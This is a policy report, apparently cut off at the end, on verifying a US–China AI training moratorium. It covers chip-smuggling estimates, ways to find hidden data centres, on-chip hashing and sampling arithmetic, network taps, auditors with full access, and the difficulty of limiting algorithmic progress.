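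China's imports of AI chips could soon matter more than its domestic production. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Legal imports are easier to count because Nvidia keeps a record of the sale.

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

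The estimate combines two methods. One starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then increases it for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, most likely about a quarter, a rate suggested by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total is eight times higher at a 10% detection rate than at 80%. This method produces a central estimate of 530,000.

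The other method starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, which it puts at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two methods, which makes the combined range narrower than either. But some of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

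Other estimates are broadly similar. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million, and Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million H100s. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's figure builds on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and Epoch AI took part of its method from the same work.

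The American stock matters at least as much for a treaty. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If that share applies to a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, the United States has almost 16 million and could hide 160,000 by leaving 1% off its declaration. China, with about two million, would have to leave out 8% to hide as many. Chinese inspectors would therefore need a more accurate count of American chips than American inspectors would need of Chinese ones.

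### Which evidence reveals which sites

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI built in Tennessee, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, and drew about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double this. The table applies the Colossus rate to smaller sites. It also lists the evidence that Scher and colleagues rate as useful at each size and their deadline for bringing such sites under monitoring, counted from the start of the agreement.

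| H100-equivalents at the site | Power at 1.5 kW each | Useful evidence besides the owner's declaration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records, inspections | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records, inspections | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Sales records, inspections, interviews; satellite images help a little | Day 10 |
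| 100 | 150 kW | Inspections, interviews, monitoring of the black market | Day 100 |
| 16 | 24 kW | Monitoring of the black market, informants | Year 2 |

A site with 100,000 chips needs large transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Someone could bury the lines, but the digging would probably show up in satellite images too. A data centre would be easier to hide in a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. The smallest entry in the table, 24 kilowatts, is about what an ordinary small business uses, and no electricity company would notice it.

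Cooling equipment can show whether a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow each building on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged one building operational in June 2025 because the image showed coloured streaks where cooling fans were turning. Later images showed water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside another building. From this and other evidence, Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents and that its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts.

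Analysts needed information about the hardware, as well as the images, to estimate the chip count. Huawei's chips do less work per watt, so this campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who assumed the Colossus rate would have counted 113,000 H100-equivalents, which is 40% too many. For a site with newer chips, an estimate based on electricity use would be too low, possibly by a lot. Huawei built the campus openly, after an official ceremony, so the study shows how well analysts can measure a known site but not how well they could find a hidden one.

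To find data centres with fewer than about 1,000 chips, governments would rely more on purchase records and on people who know about the sites. A hidden data centre needs servers, cooling equipment and generators, whose suppliers might have kept invoices. It also needs engineers and technicians, who could report it. If each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 10% if ten people know and 87% if 200 know. A government hiding a site could reduce this chance by choosing loyal staff, who would all be less likely to report it.

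In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and use satellite images only as a supplement. They admit that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the chips and how well they lie. Intelligence is also less useful in a treaty because a third country can't easily check what another country's spies claim to have found.

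Size is also an unreliable guide if a cheater spreads chips over many small, connected sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The extra sites would still need more buildings and staff, which would create more potential witnesses, but satellites would be of little use in finding them.

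### The search plan in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose starting to locate chips before the agreement takes effect. Each government would already be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory, and intelligence agencies would be gathering their own information about other countries' sites. On the first day, domestic officials and international inspectors would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and make sure that nobody removed any chips. These sites could keep serving customers while inspectors set up their equipment.

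By day 10, authorities would have found the clusters of more than 1,000 chips, mainly by tracing sales and interviewing the people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would have found those of more than 100 chips. The search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would take two years. Owners of clusters too small to guard separately would have to move their chips to shared, monitored buildings, but they would still own the chips and could use them for permitted work. International inspectors would accompany the larger transfers. Governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity in the shared buildings. They could also pay for broken chips so that nobody repaired them in secret.

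This order would bring most of the world's AI chips under monitoring quickly, because a few companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would still need enough trained people to arrive at all the big sites at once.

The deadlines are better suited to preventing frontier training than to enforcing the draft's own limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of just under 10,000 chips could go unmonitored until day 10. By then it would still be months away from 10^26 FLOP, but it could have passed 10^24 about a week earlier. A cluster of just under 100 chips would take about eight months to reach 10^24 and might go unmonitored for two years. Governments would therefore depend on most owners to obey the ban before anyone came to check.

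### Old chips or only new ones

Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that governments should monitor only new chips, because old ones are hard to find and new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. On current trends, the prediction about new chips is correct. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia in 2026 would alone exceed the whole stock at the end of 2025. If the stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, chips from before 2026 would make up 40% of it by the end of 2026 and about 6% by the end of 2028.

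But the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 1% of the 22 million old H100-equivalents stayed hidden and ran as one cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in two and a half hours and 10^26 in about ten days, however many new chips inspectors were watching elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also doubt that governments could rely on owners to volunteer their old chips, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some.

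AI chips probably last three to six years, so most hidden chips would fail during a ten-year moratorium. Meanwhile, better algorithms could make the remaining chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years of progress at that rate, 10,000 chips could do what would take 270,000 of the same chips today.

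These numbers are therefore a reason to prioritise searching for old chips, at least for the first several years. The case is strongest under the hardwired pause, when only old chips could train a frontier model. Governments could still begin by registering new chips, which is easier and would limit the later search. If the stock keeps growing at the present rate, the number of unregistered chips to find will multiply by about 2.5 with each year they wait.

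## Checking what the chips are used for

After inspectors count the chips in a data centre, they still have to find out whether those chips are training a banned model or running a permitted one. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed power readings from inside a data centre don't yet show reliably what kind of work it is doing, even when the owner doesn't try to disguise it. Inspectors therefore need evidence about the computation itself. But the computation involves the owner's models, its customers' questions and perhaps its military work, which the owner won't want to show a rival.

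Several research groups have designed systems that would let inspectors check facts about data they never see. Most of these systems depend on new devices or unusually secure chips, and nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a determined state. A proposal from August 2026 would send auditors into the companies instead.

### Snapshots and training records

Later designs build on the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory and store a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing a single parameter would change the hash, and nobody can work out the parameters from the hash. The owner would keep the parameters themselves, along with the data, code and settings used to train the model and copies of the model saved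 during training.

Inspectors would later choose some chips at random and read their hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the matching model and a training record that leads to it. To test the record, the inspectors would pick two saved copies of the model, repeat the training steps between them on the same data, and check whether the result was close to the second copy. They would do this on a small cluster of chips that both sides trusted, and would learn only whether the record was genuine and whether the training broke the rules.

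Training and inference leave different traces in such a log. A chip that only runs a finished model holds the same parameters from one snapshot to the next, and their hash matches that of a model the owner has declared. During training, the parameters keep changing, and so do their hashes.

The scheme is vulnerable to false records. A developer who had trained a model in a banned run might invent a series of saved copies to make it look like the product of a much smaller run. Shavit left open how to design a record that nobody could fake. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, explored ways for a developer to prove which data produced a model, which would also help to show how much computation the training took. Two years after Shavit's paper, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for catching such fakes as an open problem. The scheme also assumes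 that owners can't tamper with the software on their chips and that governments have tracked the chips since they left the factory.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Let f be the share of chips that the owner is misusing, and s the number of chips that inspectors pick at random. One check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and all s checks miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance of finding at least one misused chip is therefore:

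P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If the owner misuses 5% of its chips, 59 checks give P = 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Smaller violations take more checks:

| Share of chips misused | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Inspectors need roughly 3/f checks for a 95% chance of finding a misused chip, where f is the share of chips being misused. That share depends on the total number of chips. A cheater who needs 5,000 chips would have to misuse 5% of a stock of 100,000, but only 0.1% of a stock of five million. The United States has almost 16 million H100-equivalents, by the estimate in the last section. If 10,000 of them were training a banned model, inspectors would need about 4,800 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

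This simple version assumes that a check always exposes a misused chip. Shavit's own calculation accounts for how often chips take snapshots, which matters a great deal for short runs. Ten thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days. Suppose they make up 5% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot about once a day, at random times, 90% of the misused chips will hold evidence of the run, and inspectors will need 65 checks instead of 59. If each chip takes a snapshot only about once every ten days, 21% will hold evidence, and inspectors will need about 290 checks.

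The owner also mustn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or it could keep the banned work off those chips. Inspectors learn nothing from sampling about chips that aren't on their list.

False alarms also limit how many checks inspectors can usefully make. If one in a thousand checks on properly used chips fails because of a faulty chip or a software error, inspectors who make 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a country that has done nothing wrong. They have the same chance of catching a country that misuses 0.1% of its chips. To use large samples, they would need a way to find out why a check failed.

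### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the declared work produce the declared models and outputs? Do those models meet the agreed rules? Have the known data centres done any undeclared work? Are there hidden chips? They describe six sets of methods, which they call layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. They drew on 18 expert interviews and limited their study to uses of thousands of chips for several months, so smaller violations could go undetected.

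The on-chip layer relies on security features in the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can sign a log of the code, data and models it handles. With confidential computing, two parties send encrypted data to a program that both have read, and the chip reveals only the program's result. An inspector could use this to test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

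Both countries would have to trust the chip, which would be difficult when one of them designed it and may have contributed to its flaws. Chip security features also have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

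Two other layers use separate devices. Network taps would copy a sample of the data that chips send one another, and inspectors would check whether it matched the declared work. The most revealing data passes between neighbouring chips, through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign before anyone could tap it. Taps further from the chips are easier to fit but reveal less. If the chips encrypt their traffic, inspectors would also need the keys.

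Sensors for power, heat and electromagnetic signals would help inspectors estimate a site's total computing without identifying each job. Trusted chips would repeat samples of the declared jobs to check that they were real, and the sensors would show whether the site had done much more work than those jobs required. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days available in a month. If the owner can account for 95% of them, 15,000 chip-days remain unexplained. At half the chips' peak rate, that is enough for 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cheater could reach 10^24 in less than two months while staying within the unexplained 5%. Reaching 10^26 would take almost 13 years. Sensors are therefore much better suited to a ban on frontier-scale runs than to the limit in the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues recommend them only where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable.

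The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. A whistleblower programme could let employees read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that nobody would have to risk seeking one out.

| Layer | What it measures | Who must trust what | What inspectors learn | State of readiness |
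|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and models used | Both sides trust the AI chip | Signed logs and test results | On some chips now, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic between chips | Both sides trust the taps and the chips that analyse the data | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and recomputation | Power, heat and other signals; repeated samples of work | Both sides trust the sensors and a small cluster | Whether declared work explains the total | Unsolved technical problems |
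| Whistleblowers | What staff have seen | Staff trust inspectors to protect them | Reports of violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers and inconsistencies | The owner trusts inspectors to keep to agreed topics | Answers within those topics | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked files | Each country trusts its own agency | Whatever the agency can get | In use now |

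The owner and the inspectors would both have to trust a tap or sensor. The owner fears a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors fear that the owner will alter the readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design. The owner could scan every device and take a few apart, and the inspectors could seal the devices and return at random times to check the seals.

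The trusted cluster would follow similar rules. Inspectors would supply and guard the chips, and the owner would control the room around them. The owner could cut every outside connection, block radio signals and search people as they left. The owner would also restrict the cluster's reports to a few words, such as "pass" or "fail", so that little else could leak.

### The Oxford design

Harack and colleagues, many of them at Oxford, planned for harder conditions. They assumed that developers would learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military work. They therefore proposed separating the collection of evidence from its analysis.

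Devices at the owner's data centre would hash the data, code and parameters that the chips used, and the inspectors would receive the hashes. The owner would keep the data and later send it, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes, run tests that the inspectors had supplied, and report only the results, so neither country would see the other's data.

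The hashes could come from confidential computing on the AI chips or from special networking equipment in sealed enclosures. Harack and colleagues prefer not to depend on new security features in the AI chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Networking devices can be simpler, and both countries could watch them being made in an older factory or test them afterwards. The two methods could also be used together, so that a flaw in the AI chips wouldn't undermine the hashes from the network.

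To stop a developer from copying a banned model before anyone noticed, the data centre could encrypt every new model with two keys, one held by each country, so that not even its developer could use it. The inspectors would release their key after the model passed its tests in the neutral centre. However, this would give a rival power over valuable property. Inspectors could withhold their key until the developer had answered their questions, or invent questions to delay a competitor's product.

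Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after a few years of serious effort. The neutral centre is one of the things still missing. Secrets from both countries would pass through it, making it an exceptionally attractive target for spies, and they list a realistic plan for building one as future work.

### Taps without a shared chip

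*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that aims to work without any chip that both countries trust. Network taps would hash the traffic of existing AI servers. Inspectors would then pick a random sample, and the owner would feed the original data into a sealed environment at the same site. Each country would repeat the computation there on hardware it trusted, and the two would compare results. The confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

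*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the taps to every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Taps at that boundary are cheap because relatively little data crosses it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, compared with 0.2–1.5% for taps inside it. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million at the boundary and $20 million to $150 million inside.

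Repeating a computation on different chips may not give the same answer, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A cheater could blame any discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that these rounding decisions are predictable and that software can reproduce them exactly. This is encouraging, though the software may be slow. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an entire AI chip would cost about 10,000 times as much as running it. Simulating only the rounding might cost less.

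*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a more tolerant approach. A device records all traffic from the isolated chips, and the owner must show that randomly chosen outputs are close to what a permitted computation would have produced. A cheater could hide a message in any difference between the two. If a site sent out ten million tokens a second and recomputation left 0.01 bits of each token unexplained (both numbers are invented), a cheater could hide at most 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending out a 100-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take about six months.

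The same gap is wide enough for a cheater to hide about 540 million tokens a day of the trial answers used in reinforcement learning, at 16 bits a token. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* similarly argues that developers could probably work around the basic checks, because existing prototypes for verifying inference leave so much slack. It suggests making developers account for more than 95% of their computation and wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new versions of a model, and frequent wipes would erase each version before the developer could finish loading it onto the machines that generate the next trial answers. Such measures could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough.

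Cankaya wants the taps to identify every computation, because inspectors could then check almost any rule, including rules on how people use a model. A moratorium on training may not need that much. He also points out that the system doesn't have to be impenetrable, because a government that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. A check could fail because of cheating or a stray cosmic ray, so he wants the two countries to agree beforehand on how to investigate failures.

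### Slow connections

Governments could also make large training runs impractical without examining the computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the updates that chips exchange during training. The paper considers this possible with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code.

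Suppose each group of 128 chips has an outside connection that carries one megabyte a second. At four bytes per token, that is 250,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for serving customers. To train a model together, the groups would have to exchange an update for every parameter. For a 100-billion-parameter model, each exchange would involve 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send. An ordinary training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

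Developers are learning to train with fewer data exchanges between groups of chips, so the limit on connection speed would have to tighten over time. It also wouldn't restrict training within a group, and a single group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Slow connections could therefore stop a frontier-scale run but still allow a cheater willing to wait months to break the MIRI limit.

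### Why combine imperfect methods

None of these methods is good enough alone. If three of them each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. In the invented example from Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors with a 60% chance of detecting a failed attempt made a deal possible. Two independent methods with a 40% chance each would slightly exceed that, with a combined chance of 64%.

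The gain from combining methods depends on their failing for different reasons. To evade both a network tap and a whistleblower programme, a cheater would need a technical trick and loyal staff. But network taps and sensors might both send their data to the same trusted cluster, and anyone who corrupted it would defeat both. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can also fail together, because staff loyal enough not to report a violation may also lie convincingly about it.

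Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers gave a false alarm in 5% of years, an honest country would face at least one in 26% of years. Inspectors could require a second layer to confirm the first, but they would then miss some violations that only one layer had caught.

### Hardware tests in 2026

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two hardware projects under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200s and checking the chips' work by recomputing it. It is also developing methods for hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster for a government-funded red team, a group assigned to attack the system. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its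 findings, including failures.

Amodo gives no results for either project. Both are also much smaller than a treaty would need, because a rack holds at most several dozen chips and a frontier data centre holds 100,000 or more. A successful test on one rack would show that the method works in principle, but not that inspectors could install and guard thousands of taps, or that the system could resist a government with years to study copies of it. Lucid's red team is the more informative of the two arrangements on whether the system could resist such a government, because its members are trying to cheat.

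### Auditors with full access

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, say that governments needn't wait for any of this. The two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The auditors could walk through data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

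Much of the monitoring already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and continuously log experiments. Auditors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask what each was for, while AI systems could search the rest of the records for anything suspicious. Auditors could also check rules that would be hard to check with a tap, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without supervision, or a list of subjects on which companies may continue to train their models.

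Governments could start whole-lab inspections as soon as they agreed and had found enough qualified auditors, while the hardware still needs years of development. Some supporters of technical verification accept part of this argument for inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that more access, including physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues agree that governments could set up checks that rely on people comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

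The proposal is weakest on secrecy. Choussat and Khoja argue that little secrecy would be lost because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs, publish their research and share discoveries on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack computers. These leaks are real, but an auditor with access to the whole code base could learn how everything fits together, while a spy gets fragments and has to guess what is missing. The country that is ahead would also give away more than it received.

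Choussat and Khoja compare their auditors to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads on each other's bases. Those inspectors could count a warhead without learning how to build one, but an auditor who reads a company's training code learns how to build the model. The missile-factory sensor in the INF Treaty is a closer precedent for what companies would want, because it gave inspectors the answer to one question and concealed the rest. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues for new tools because they could make AI rules credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets.

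Hardware systems and auditors are more evenly matched on how much the two countries would have to trust each other. A hardware system requires each country to believe that its rival hasn't sabotaged the devices, which few officials could judge for themselves. Auditors are easier to understand, and they can notice things that no engineer thought to measure, but they would rely on logs that the company controls. In Cankaya's worst case, a government conspires with all of its companies. Such a government could give auditors edited logs while a separate team trained the banned model at a military site. Choussat and Khoja would address this by comparing chip sales with the computing power that auditors can see, but as the last section showed, this can miss a cluster large enough to matter.

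The nearest existing arrangement is Anthropic's use of independent evaluators, which Amodei's proposed law would extend to every frontier company. Such evaluators could reassure the American government that a company was obeying a moratorium, with much less risk to secrecy because they don't answer to a foreign state. They would do less to reassure China, because Anthropic invited them and Chinese officials would have no more reason to trust them than Americans would have to trust a Chinese institute that vouched for Alibaba.

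Embedded evaluators could help show whether auditors would detect a hidden training run, which the debate about auditors lacks evidence on. A company could secretly start a small training run that broke the company's declared rules and measure how long the evaluators took to find it. If they missed it, foreign auditors with the same access would probably miss it too, particularly if a government was helping to hide it.

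Governments could also rely on auditors first and shift towards hardware later. Choussat and Khoja think that whole-lab inspection could sustain a slowdown for many years, during which engineers could develop better technical checks. Governments might begin with auditors and cheap taps at the boundaries of the largest data centres, then narrow the auditors' access as the devices proved reliable. Some of the harm would be permanent, however, because the auditors would still know what they had learned before better devices were installed.

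## Restricting AI research and checking compliance

Even if inspectors could account for every large training run, researchers could undermine the limit by finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Inspectors can detect a data centre by its power use and size, but they can't detect a better algorithm that way. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict some AI research as well as chips, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

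### How fast a limit in FLOP weakens

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, then:

years = ln(total fall) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

If the compute needed to train a given model fell 100-fold, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, would take 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 unmonitored H100s using eight-bit numbers could then train it in about a week instead of two years. At a threefold fall each year, the compute needed would fall 100-fold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3).

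The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a sixfold rate. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, and assumed that:

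capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the computation, because ln(training FLOP) could fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. This estimate depends heavily on k, and the three families together are consistent with anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

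MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with record-low computation between 2023 and 2025. The median trend was a sixteenfold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was sixtyfold. The paper forecasts a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

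| Yearly fall | Source | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 8 months |

These rates are all uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and explains how easily drawing trend lines can go wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation. If that were a trend, the computation needed would fall more than 200 millionfold a year. Evidence from prices supports the lower rates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026),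 better algorithms cut the cost of running open models that reach a given score on a science test by 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

Governments could respond by lowering their limits, but to keep pace with a threefold fall, they would have to cut the 16-chip allowance to a single chip within two and a half years. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

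Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals 1.8 years of progress if the computation needed falls threefold each year. The MIRI draft would have officials test models from approved training runs to see whether algorithms were improving, but these tests might give little warning of another jump.

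### Whether a moratorium would slow the decline

The estimates describe a period when the industry was expanding quickly and developers could freely copy its best work. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the computation. During a moratorium, people could keep distilling existing models, but distillation alone wouldn't take them past the best of them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more computation, while better techniques have mostly reduced the computation needed for existing capabilities. The fastest rates in the table are therefore a better guide to how quickly today's abilities will spread than to how soon someone could build superintelligence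 on a few chips.

Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Training computation for the most computation-heavy models has grown about fivefold each year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so developers have kept getting larger gains from the same algorithms. A cap on training computation would stop those gains from growing. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the runs a treaty would ban.

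A cap on computing could also make new ideas harder to test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. However, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that caps on computing alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

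The two findings are compatible because Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by their contribution to progress, and the half that needed few chips may have contributed less than half of it. A cap would probably slow research somewhat, but the estimates behind this are very uncertain, so it would be risky for a treaty to rely on it.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft would prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or more efficient to train, including better algorithms for pretraining, post-training and inference. The ban could extend to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. It would also cover research that makes cheating easier, including work on manufacturing chips outside the monitored supply chain and on designing more efficient AI chips, which would reduce the electricity a hidden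 data centre uses.

Work on AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Some research close to what is banned would be legal but monitored. Approved training runs would have to use known methods, for instance those on an official list. Developers could also train older models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP.

Under the draft, each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Researchers who came across a forbidden technique by accident would report it through a secure channel. To prevent evasion, each government would be responsible for its own part in cross-border work, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

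The boundary between restricted and permitted research would be hard to draw. An engineer who finds a faster way to train a self-driving system may also have found a faster way to train a language model. Safety research has the same problem. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into popular products.

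A ban that stopped safety research would also defeat the purpose of the halt, which Scher and colleagues want to last until researchers can reliably control advanced AI. Joint safety work may help the agreement last. In one example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries have reason to keep to a pause for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if each does matching safety research that the other can verify.

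### Twenty-eight ways to check

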